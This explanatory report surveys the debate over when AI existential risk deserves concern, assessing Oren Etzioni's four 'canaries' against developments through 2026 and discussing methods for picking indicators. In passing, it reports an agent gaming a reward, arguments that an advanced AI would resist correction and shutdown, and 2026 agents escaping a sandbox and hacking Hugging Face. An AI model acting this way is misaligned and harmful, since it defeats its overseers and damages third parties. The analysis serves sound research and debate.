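# Between Alarm and Dismissal: How to Reason About When AI Existential Risk Deserves Concern

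## What the dispute is about, and what lies between its two ends

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People who study AI disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, and they disagree at least as much about whether the risk deserves serious concern now, later, or never.

*The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues, 2020), a report from the non-profit research group Montreal AI Ethics Institute, says that many newcomers to the field see existential risk as immediate, while others dismiss it entirely. "There is a middle path here," it adds, and it recommends an article in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni lists "canaries", warning signs that would show when to start paying attention. The passage is short and does not defend the middle path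 against either view. Both views still have prominent supporters in late 2026.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence goes further. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Writers sometimes conflate the two, but a forecast for one does not apply to the other.

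*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces the usual argument for the risk to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and to Bostrom in 2014. According to this argument, an AI that is good enough at AI research improves itself, and each improvement speeds up the next until the AI is superintelligent. If its goals differ from what people want, it has the means to pursue them anyway. Getting the goals right is hard even in small systems. Developers once trained an agent to collect points in a computer boat race, and it learned to circle for points and never finish. People who worry about the risk fear that a far more capable system would make the same sort of mistake and then resist correction, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

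### Immediate concern

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025, hold the starkest version of the alarmed view. They want the world to halt frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems. They base that demand largely on an argument about warnings, rather than on an early date for dangerous AI. They make the argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page in the book's online supplement.

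Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence able to kill everyone would not blunder early and leave people time to shut it down. Any AI disaster that humanity survives will therefore almost certainly come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to build a bioweapon, for instance, AI companies could reply that the world urgently needs better defensive AI. Smaller warning signs are also easy to dismiss, such as an AI that tries to escape a small fraction of the time in a contrived laboratory test. When a later AI tries more competently, the behavior is no longer news. They add that even a large shock may change little, since research that makes viruses more dangerous went on largely as before after COVID.

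Much depends on the first step, which assumes a sharp gap between systems too weak to take over and systems clever enough to hide their aims. If ability and misbehaviour grow together gradually, serious but survivable failures should happen along the way, and some of them might be hard to misinterpret.

The past year has tested the argument a little. In their anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. The best-known target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code and models. Yudkowsky and Soares had described the world's response to earlier signs as a collective shrug in 2025, but this time the response was louder. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei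 and Sam Altman, called for stronger safeguards and a slower pace. President Trump, however, called the fears a hoax, and several eminent researchers read the incident as a lapse in ordinary security, which is close to the misreading Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted. Neither of them has softened his position, and the day before the anniversary, Soares (2026) urged readers in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* to heed the warning signs at once.

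Others see the risk as urgent because they expect it soon. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a meaningful risk of AI taking over within six to twelve months. He puts the chance of a disastrous end at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He also sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. These are one person's judgements, and a "disastrous" end could fall short of extinction. He proposes pausing progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up, which is narrower than a general halt.

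### Dismissal

The most famous line on the other side is attributed to Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain and co-founded the teaching company Coursera. In 2015 he reportedly said that worrying about existential risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, though Brookings gives the remark only second-hand. The comparison implies that the problem is remote and that people can deal with it when it comes. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a reply that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies already spend heavily on making AI more capable. According to this reply, a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

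In a September 2026 television interview, Ng still called extinction fears "much more science fiction than science", as Asianet Newsable reported in *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*. The following month he told a conference in New Delhi that companies talk up the danger to get publicity, impress investors, and win rules that would shut out free rival models. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), which reports his remarks there, also quotes him as saying that technology "just doesn't work that way".

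This argument differs from the one about Mars. Someone who thinks the danger is merely distant should worry more as AI improves, but someone who thinks technology cannot do this sort of thing would need a different kind of evidence to become more worried. Companies may well gain from frightening people, but that doesn't affect whether the fear is justified. It also doesn't explain Yudkowsky and Soares's views well, because although they are selling a book, they don't have an AI model to sell.

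Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face did what people had asked of them, and he blames leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that were supposed to contain them. In Seoul on 12 October, he also argued that no dominating system can appear suddenly, because AI advances gradually and in many fields, according to Park Ji-eun's (2026) Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*.

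*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine *Noema*, makes the most careful and the mildest case on this side. It grants that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility". The essay identifies three ways one species has driven another extinct: competing for resources, hunting, and altering the environment. It argues that AI fits none of them for now. AI needs people to mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive. The essay concedes that this reason would disappear once machines run the whole supply chain, but it expects that to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene.

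They conclude that existential risk should not be a *global priority*, because attention is finite and present harms such as surveillance and manipulation need it more. They liken the opposite view to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. The comparison works against arguments from a tiny probability, but not against Christiano, who thinks the probability is about a half. A survey of past extinctions also leaves out any cause that has not yet produced one.

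Both camps compare AI with aviation. Ng points out that engineers cannot control aeroplanes perfectly but have made them very safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults, and he thinks AI is in the middle of that process. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite crash investigations, along with the Apollo 1 fire, after which engineers traced the probable cause to particular wires and rebuilt the spacecraft. They argue that AI companies cannot trace a model's misbehaviour to its source in this way, so the companies retrain the model until the misbehaviour becomes rare. Whether Ng's analogy holds is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's view. It depends on whether developers can diagnose failures and whether those failures are small enough to survive.

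### Four questions inside one

"Should we worry yet?" combines at least four questions, and opponents in the dispute are often answering different ones.

Whether and when AGI will arrive gets the most attention. Brookings cites a survey, published in March 2025, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question was about one method, so a researcher could agree with the majority and still expect AGI soon by another.

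How dangerous AGI would be is a separate question, and so is how much warning people would get. The dispute about warning is over *lead time*, the time between a warning and the danger it warns of. LeCun expects gradual change, and the *Noema* essay lists checkpoints. The cybersecurity specialist Zack Korman told Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that he expects security failures to give humanity plenty of chances to learn and to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no clear alarm.

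The remaining question is *preparation time*, meaning how long it takes to put adequate safeguards in place once work begins. It gets much less discussion than arrival dates do. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that safeguards may take longer to develop than AGI itself, in which case even a distant arrival date would not leave enough time. They also quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who takes the opposite view and compares early safety work to designing airbags before anyone has thought of the car. If AGI is twenty years away and safeguards take twenty-five, the work is already five years late, whereas safeguards that take two years would leave three to spare even if AGI were only five years away.

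Because the questions are separate, people who agree on one may still disagree on others. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about dates. Kokotajlo gives a probability of more than 50%, and Erdil about 20%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Yet *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that they agreed the situation is serious enough to demand a workable plan. Patel had expected much more of a debate.

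The reverse case is Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator. He expects AI to be improving itself within a year, which puts him near Christiano on timing. But he told Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, that the chance of doom by 2050 is "literally zero". He thinks no single system can take control of the future, because many players are competing to develop AI in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre. He also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body has been discarded for a silicon one. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether the minds in the silicon still count as humanity, so two people could agree on every event in such a forecast and report different probabilities of doom.

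### Positions in between

In this report, a middle position neither treats existential catastrophe from AI as imminent nor dismisses it. It also specifies what would raise or lower concern, or what to do in the meantime. Most middle positions fall into four kinds.

1. Worry only after a sign. Etzioni's canaries belong here, and the checkpoints of Richards and colleagues come close, though they want some research on the risk to continue regardless.
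2. Prepare now and escalate on a sign. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that enforcement tools should be ready before a deadly accident makes a US–China deal possible; if-then commitments, promises to take a stated action once AI reaches a stated capability, follow the same logic.
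3. Build resilience whatever the date. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommends defences that are useful on any timeline, and Richards and colleagues likewise think that work on today's harms, such as manipulation by AI systems, also lowers the later risk.
4. Spread effort over early and late dates. Someone who takes both 2029 and 2040 seriously would pay for quick measures that could help within two years and also for slow research that could not.

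Each kind depends on different answers to the four questions. Waiting for a sign is safe only if lead time exceeds preparation time, so it requires good estimates of both. Preparing in advance leaves less work to do when the sign comes, but some of that effort is wasted if it never does. Resilience doesn't require a date, but it works only if ordinary defences still hold against very capable systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists. Spreading effort across possible dates makes sense only while the dates remain uncertain, and it can leave too little for the early ones.

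The case for waiting also depends on someone keeping the assessment up to date. The Brookings commentary of July 2025 accepts that the risk must eventually be faced but says there is "plenty of time" because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. Fourteen months later, Yudkowsky and colleagues described agents that automate hours of a programmer's work and swarms of agents that coordinate to obtain resources and internet access. The commentary may still be right about the danger, but its estimate of the time left needs updating.

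## The warning signs Oren Etzioni named in 2020, and what became of them

Anyone who proposes waiting for warning signs has to name them. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, did so in February 2020 in *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, the MIT Technology Review article that the Montreal report recommended as a middle path. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, quoted the whole article and answered it passage by passage in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* (2020). When Etzioni wrote, the best-known voice assistants could barely hold a conversation. A reader in late 2026 can check what happened to each sign.

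Before 2020, Etzioni had complained about news coverage of AI's possible long-term risks. He blamed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he said relied on surveys of AI researchers, and cited a survey of his own against it. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that he had not addressed the book's actual case. In October 2020, he told the philosopher John Etchemendy in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* that he had tired of the "speculative back and forth". One side says it could happen in five years and the other cannot prove a negative, so he wanted something a scientist could check.

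### The argument

Etzioni's article makes its case in four steps.

1. Human-level AI is a long way off. Etzioni thought AI was "decades away from the versatile abilities of a five-year-old child".
2. Before it arrives, AI will gain certain fundamental new abilities. These are the canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. A canary "collapses" when AI gains the ability in question.
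3. Once a canary collapses, people will have "ample time" to design off-switches and to decide which red lines AI must not cross.
4. Until then, the worry distracts people from problems that AI already causes, such as its effect on jobs and its use in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. Ng's remark about Mars is "entirely correct" until the canaries start dying.

Etzioni's conclusion depends mostly on the third step, and he gives no argument for it. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, wrote that Etzioni seems to concede that superintelligence would be incredibly dangerous if nobody prepared for it, and that it would follow human-level AI so quickly that preparation would by then be too late. If that is right, all the useful time to prepare lies between the first collapse and human-level AI, and Etzioni doesn't estimate how long that is.

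Etzioni also told Etchemendy that if no canary has collapsed, the danger is "still just hypothetical", decades or perhaps centuries away. That follows only if AI cannot become dangerous without a canary on his list collapsing first, and he calls the list illustrative rather than comprehensive.

Etzioni refused to count the Turing test as a warning sign. A machine passes the test if a person conversing with it can't tell it from a human. He thought a machine that passed would already have human-level intelligence, so passing would come too late to serve as a warning. Etchemendy disagreed, because programs have done well on the test by fooling the judge, for example by changing the subject when they have no sensible answer. Etzioni conceded that this happens in the test as people usually run it. His own version would start with the full SAT, the American college entrance exam, including essays,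 and then move on to chat about films and the weather.

Etzioni excludes success at games from his warning signs because people do most of the work behind it. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, he credited the engineers who had framed the problem and designed the solution. He says much the same of machine learning in general, comparing it to baby penguins "fishing" when their parents catch the fish, chew it and drop it into their mouths. People likewise choose the problem and prepare the data, and the machine only finds the statistical patterns. A good canary, then, should come before human-level AI and show a machine taking over work that people used to do for it, a standard his own four canaries meet unevenly.

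### AI that sets its own learning problems

Etzioni's first canary, or warning sign, is a machine that can frame its own learning problems. People do this when they decide to learn to drive, sign up for lessons, notice that they are weak at parallel parking, and practise it. Etzioni told Etchemendy that such a program would choose what to learn, label the data, and write the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong its answers are so that training can reduce the error. Etchemendy thought this the best of the four canaries. Kokotajlo also accepted it as a canary, and guessed in 2020 that machines probably wouldn't reach this point within ten years.

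Machines took over some of those parts early. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers had a model label which of two answers was less harmful. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions, which are similar to loss functions and score a robot's behaviour during training. GPT-4's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. In both cases, though, people had decided what the machine should learn.

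Kirgis and colleagues tested a larger share of the job in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that the difficulty now lies in producing research that specialists would accept, since the agents could already build and run the experiments. People also still chose the questions that the agents worked on.

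The companies' own accounts are consistent with this. When OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September 2026, it said that people still set its research priorities. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a conference panel on self-improving AI that opened with a scenario for early 2027 in which agents write most of the code and humans still design the experiments.

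So this warning sign has appeared only in part, and by the time it appears in full, it might be very late as a warning. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two, as it begins to automate AI research. A machine that chose its own research problems and solved them well would already be doing that. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, agrees that research abilities are advancing very rapidly, but he denies that any milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. On his view, the sign could appear in full and still leave people a good deal of time. Etzioni's article doesn't help to choose between these two views.

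### Human-level driving

Etzioni's second criterion requires more than a good crash record, though such a record counts towards it. He wanted companies to deploy limited self-driving cars as soon as the cars reduced accidents, but he said this canary would collapse only "when human-level driving is achieved". His example of what machines got wrong was a person in a wheelchair crossing the street.

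The crash record is very good. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's taxis with nobody at the wheel against estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and found 85% fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or worse. However, the researchers work for Waymo, and such comparisons depend on how the human rate is estimated, because people fail to report many minor crashes. The mileage was also too small to show much about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over that distance.

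Self-driving cars still have trouble with the rare situations that worried Etzioni. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. The same month, it recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. An ordinary driver can usually cope with both situations. Waymo chooses the areas where its cars operate, and remote staff provide guidance in situations the software can't handle.

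Driverless cars have passed the human level within those areas, judged by injuries, but they still can't drive wherever and whenever a competent person could. Etzioni didn't say which standard he meant by "human-level driving."

This canary is also doubtful evidence about general intelligence. Waymo's cars took more than fifteen years of specialised engineering and use detailed maps and expensive sensors. By the standard Etzioni applied to AlphaGo, much of the credit belongs to the engineers. Englander noticed the opposite problem, that AI might become able to drive while safety concerns kept the cars off the road. An observer who watched only for deployed cars would then miss the canary's collapse.

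### AI doctors

Etzioni accepted in 2020 that AI could read medical images with superhuman accuracy, but he called this a small part of a doctor's job. An AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. It would also need to come close to human doctors "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances".

The largest trials still concern the narrow task of reading images. In Sweden's MASAI trial, nearly 106,000 women had breast screening either with AI support or with the standard reading by two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. The result is impressive for patients, but it hardly bears on this warning sign, since radiologists still made the decisions and Etzioni had set image-reading aside.

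*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) came closer to his criterion. In 159 scenarios, actors playing patients consulted either Google's system AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text, without being told which. Specialists who reviewed the consultations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. However, typing suits a language model better than a doctor, who would normally see and examine the patient. The actors had also learned their cases from a script.

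Ordinary people are harder to interview. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. When the language models were given written medical scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When members of the public worked through the same scenarios with a model's help, they named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. This was partly because users left out important details and the models didn't ask for them. Getting the relevant details from a patient is the first item on Etzioni's list, and these systems did worst at it, though they dated from 2024 and newer models may well ask better questions.

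The warning sign of AI doctors has not appeared. AI has matched or outperformed doctors at several parts of their job under controlled conditions, but nobody has shown that it can do the whole job with real patients and unexpected complications. As with driving, law and liability may keep a capable system out of the clinic for some time, so the absence of AI doctors from hospitals is weak evidence about what AI can do.

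### Substantive dialogue

Etzioni wrote that his fourth canary, or warning sign, would be Amazon's assistant Alexa holding "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic". He once told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." The question resembles a Winograd schema, a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can resolve only by knowing something about the world; here, "it" must be the trophy.

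A commenter under Kokotajlo's post pointed out that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had already raised the best machine score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. Three months before Etzioni's article appeared, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi et al., 2019), a paper from his own institute, reported a system that scored 90.1%. The researchers doubted that it had acquired common sense and suspected that it exploited accidental patterns in the questions. Another commenter argued that a free conversation with an expert questioner would be much more telling, because a rigid test format invites developers to aim at the test.

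AI systems could converse freely within three years. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing section and 700 on mathematics, which covers most of the exam Etzioni had wanted to set. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people hold five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine simultaneously, then say which was the human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a particular persona, the judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Without the persona, it did far worse. Etzioni and Etchemendy had both called this kind of test easy to fool, and five minutes of small talk isn't the "careful and methodical and comprehensive" examination Etzioni had in mind.

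But the canary required only substantive dialogue on a rich topic, and by any ordinary reading AI systems have provided that since 2023. Etzioni came close to agreeing at the end of that year. He said in GeekWire's *NY Times vs. Microsoft, plus Oren Etzioni on AI in 2023* that the biggest surprise was the arrival of general tools "which you can talk to about anything" and which had a "somewhat limited but very real intelligence". Because he had defined the canary by what the machine could do, this warning sign has appeared even if the systems talk without understanding, as he had argued about GPT-3 in 2020.

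### What Etzioni has said since

His remark about general tools also undercuts the first step of his argument. In 2020 he described AI systems as "idiots savants", each built separately for one narrow task, and gave this as a reason to think human-level AI was far away. By the end of 2023 he no longer thought AI was narrow, but he was no more worried about extinction, now for different reasons.

In the Technology Policy Institute's *AI: Separating Hype from Reality* (2023), a public conversation that August, Etzioni gave a new reason, based on autonomy. He said that fears of an AI takeover rest on the idea of a being with its own will, whereas generative AI was a tool with "very, very limited autonomy, if any". A self-driving car will make mistakes, but its owner still tells it where to go. He also warned against extrapolating from rapid progress, especially exponentially, and said he didn't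 believe exponential progress would continue. He granted that the technology created new threats, and that historical comparisons might not capture them.

He still held this view in early 2026, after co-founding Vercept, which makes AI agents. He said in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom* (2026) that agents are "power tools, but still tools working on our behalf". He said an agent may save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one, and that "artificial reliability" was "still a ways off". His own fear was that thousands of agents could flood elections with coordinated fake media. GeekWire's account of the conversation doesn't mention the canaries.

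Autonomy and reliability would be reasonable indicators, perhaps better ones than driving or medicine, but Etzioni hasn't offered them as canaries or said how much of either would change his mind. In July 2026 the agents in OpenAI's evaluation left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Someone who shares his view can say, as LeCun does, that the agents were pursuing a task people had set them. That defence would apply to almost any misbehaviour by a system that people have instructed, so it would help to know in advance what behaviour would show that a system is more than a tool.

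### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo accepts three of the canaries almost without argument: machines that set their own learning problems, AI doctors and substantive dialogue. He agrees that AI couldn't yet do any of these, and that AGI would be near once it could do any one of them. But he asks why anyone would wait until then to start preparing. He argues that preparation might take many years, and that it is naive to think of it as off-switches and red lines. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* likewise rejects the off-switch as an answer to a superintelligent machine. A commenter added that some preparation is useful only if it comes early. For example, researchers need to find out which approaches to AI are easiest to make safe well before the field has settled on an approach.

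Kokotajlo also accuses Etzioni of contradicting himself by saying both that AGI will be close when canaries collapse and that there will be ample time afterwards. This is a little unfair, because Etzioni had called a collapse "an early warning of AI breakthroughs on the horizon", and those breakthroughs could be twenty years away. But he never says how far away they are, so nobody could check his claim of "ample time".

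The two also disagree about Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the penalty for being wrong is everlasting. Etzioni sees the same reasoning in Bostrom. He reads Bostrom as saying that people must plan for very unlikely disasters as though they were inevitable. Etzioni answers with a standard objection to Pascal, that one can equally imagine a God who punishes every Christian act with everlasting hell. Since both penalties are infinite, the argument supports opposite ways of life.

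Kokotajlo replies that the probability isn't tiny. He says the chance that human-level AI arrives soon may be small but is much higher than the chance of having a car accident today or of one's house burning down, and sensible people buckle their seatbelts and buy insurance. An insured loss is finite, which limits the premium worth paying. If a house worth $300,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $300, so a premium of about that size is reasonable but one of $30,000 is not. Pascal's argument has no such limit, because an infinite loss justifies any premium at any probability.

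This answers Etzioni's objection as he stated it, but it leaves a gap. Kokotajlo compares the chance that human-level AI arrives with the chance that a house burns, but the event to insure against is a catastrophe caused by AI. Someone who thinks AGI is almost certainly harmless has no more reason to buy this insurance if they expect it soon. The technologist Jerry Kaplan holds roughly that view. He has argued that something like AGI may already be here, yet he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that he would rank extinction by AI with aliens landing tomorrow. Canaries like Etzioni's could not change his mind, because all four measure what AI can do, and Kaplan's doubt is about what it would do to people.

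The line between insurance and Pascal's wager is also unclear. Englander, who had studied the problem, knew of no principled way to separate unlikely disasters that deserve attention from those too unlikely to count, and he feared that AI might be a borderline case. Someone who values all future generations equally could rate the loss so high that even a tiny probability of it would dominate every decision, and Etzioni's objection would then apply again. A commenter on Englander's post doubted that Etzioni had read Bostrom correctly, since Bostrom's main point seemed to be that people should prepare even if dangerous AI is many decades away.

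Kokotajlo offers a parody in which someone opposes funding the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, to prepare for a pandemic. This person argues that nobody knows when a pandemic will come, that a fast-spreading local outbreak will serve as the canary, and that until then funding preparation would distract from ordinary flu. Kokotajlo wrote this as COVID-19 was starting to look like a pandemic, and his imaginary opponent concludes that cutting the agency's budget a few months earlier had been right, "since at that point the canary still lived".

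Etzioni could answer that pandemics have happened many times, so the CDC knows roughly how often they come and which measures help. He could add that no AI has ever caused an extinction, and that safeguards designed in 2020 for an unknown kind of machine might have been useless. He could also say that an outbreak becomes a pandemic in weeks, while AI takes years to develop and be adopted, with red flags like those Richards and colleagues describe appearing along the way. Both replies have some force. But the second depends on AI developing slowly, and people close to the work are less sure of that than they were. Pariser reports that at the Curve conference in autumn 2026, an employee of an AI company told the audience that "we are standing roughly in December 2019", and he wasn't the only one to make the comparison.

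The case for preparing early doesn't depend on such short timelines. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, thinks that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ord still finds an explosion credible enough to justify preparing now. Etzioni's position in 2020 was perhaps closer to this than his article suggests. He told Etchemendy that the canaries hadn't fallen, but that he was not "suggesting that we rest on our laurels", and he recommended research on cooperation between people and machines.

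### Criteria, lead time and action

Of Etzioni's four canaries, one has collapsed, two have partly collapsed, and one is still standing as he described it. That count depends on how a reader fills in his descriptions. He doesn't specify a territory, weather or crash rate for "human-level driving," or a length, topic or judge for "substantive dialogue." Two honest people could look at the same Waymo data and disagree about whether the driving canary has collapsed. Etzioni also doesn't say whether one collapse is enough for alarm, but he writes of "a canary" in the singular, which would mean the warning came around 2023.

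If it did, nobody knows how much time it left. A more precise claim might have been that dialogue would come at least fifteen years before human-level AI. People could then have compared those years with the time that safeguards need, and Etzioni's claim could have been proved wrong. What he wrote about the canaries is compatible with AGI in either 2028 or 2060, and 2028 might leave very little time to prepare.

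Etzioni also didn't give anyone a task for when a canary fell. He mentions off-switches and red lines without saying who should design them, who should pay for them or when the work should begin. In the spring of 2023, as machines were learning to hold a conversation, prominent scientists and executives signed a letter calling for a six-month moratorium on the most powerful systems. Etzioni told the Aspen audience that a moratorium would only help foreign competitors or let Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, catch up. He preferred transparency, tests before launch, clear liability for harm, and rules that restrict particular uses of AI but leave research relatively free. Those policies are defensible, and he may have been right about the moratorium. But he didn't connect any of them to the canaries or say that the warning he had described in 2020 had come.

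## How to choose indicators that should change your mind

Etzioni chose his four canaries by his own judgement, and his article gives no way to tell whether other signs would have been better. Researchers have since tried to choose more systematically. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose that experts map how advances in AI depend on one another, then watch the advances that many others depend on. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts to name worrying events and then measured how much each event would change a forecaster's mind. Neither method has a track record yet. Cremer and Whittlestone only illustrated theirs, and most of the forecasting questions in *Conditional Trees* won't have answers until 2030 or later.

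### What a good indicator has to do

A good indicator appears early, and people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether it has appeared. Developers can't easily produce it by training specifically for it. It also changes a person's belief whether or not it appears.

Finding indicators that leave enough time to prepare is harder than it sounds, because the events that reveal most about a danger tend to happen when it is close. If AI systems had already killed a million people, few would still doubt that AI could be dangerous, but that evidence would have come too late to prevent those deaths.

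Indicators are surprisingly hard to define clearly, and a precise indicator often measures something slightly different from what worried people. One expert told McCaslin and colleagues that a good warning sign would be the development of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a category that Joe Carlsmith had defined. The question-writers turned this into a question about whether Carlsmith will say, by 2030, that he is at least 90% confident that such an AI exists. That question should have a clear answer, but the answer depends partly on how cautious Carlsmith is.

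Even a detailed definition leaves room for dispute. Another of their questions is whether, by 2050, developers will have to disable or destroy an AI system that cost more than $5 million after it seeks power in one of several listed ways, which include hacking. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so someone could argue that the event has already happened. Someone else could reply that stopping some agents is different from disabling the system they run on, or agree with LeCun that the agents were doing what people had asked of them. The dispute matters because the forecasters who rated this question thought that a "yes" would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 2.4 on average.

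An indicator also loses its value if developers can produce it without the general ability it was supposed to reveal. The WinoGrande researchers suspected this had happened with pronoun puzzles. For each draft question, McCaslin and colleagues considered cases where the answer would be "yes" although nothing worrying had happened, or "no" although something had. Joining conditions with "and" helps, because a narrow trick is less likely to satisfy all of them. Ten of their 25 questions on alignment (getting an AI's goals to match what people want) combine different themes, and eight of those ten do so with "and".

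*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's study of sceptical and concerned forecasters by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, includes a demanding question of this sort. The answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems working alone have written at least five review articles in reputable academic journals and at least five apps that reached the top ten in Apple's store. This would be hard to fake, since one narrow trick could hardly achieve both. Yet the median participant in each group found the question uninformative about existential risk, so it is no use as an indicator.

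Someone can use simple arithmetic to check whether an indicator would change their mind. The probability they assign to the danger today should equal the average of the probabilities they would assign after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. If they put the danger at 10%, and would raise that to 15% after an event they consider 50% likely, they must lower it to 5% if the event doesn't happen. Someone who would be more worried if the event happened, but no less worried if it didn't, is contradicting themselves. The same arithmetic applies to people who expect no clear alarm before a catastrophe, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. If they take no comfort from the absence of an alarm, they can't consistently treat its appearance as evidence of greater danger.

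The same event can also move two people's risk estimates in opposite directions. McCaslin and colleagues asked about a world in which no aligned AGI exists by 2070. This multiplied the estimated risk of extinction by 1.5 on average for experts concerned about AI, but by 0.8 for sceptical superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of aligned AGI to mean there would be no AGI at all. People therefore need to agree on what an indicator would imply as well as how it is defined.

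### Mapping which advances depend on which

Cremer and Whittlestone base their method on the observation that some abilities make many others possible. The user first chooses an event they want warning of, then follows three steps.

1. Experts list milestones on the way to the event. The organisers ask people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher, for instance, describes the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone, namely overcoming it.
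2. Experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means, at a minimum, that progress on A allows further progress on B. The group argues about the arrows and votes if it can't agree.
3. Experts pick out the canaries. A canary is a milestone with many arrows leading out of it, or a bottleneck that controls access to some very important later milestone.

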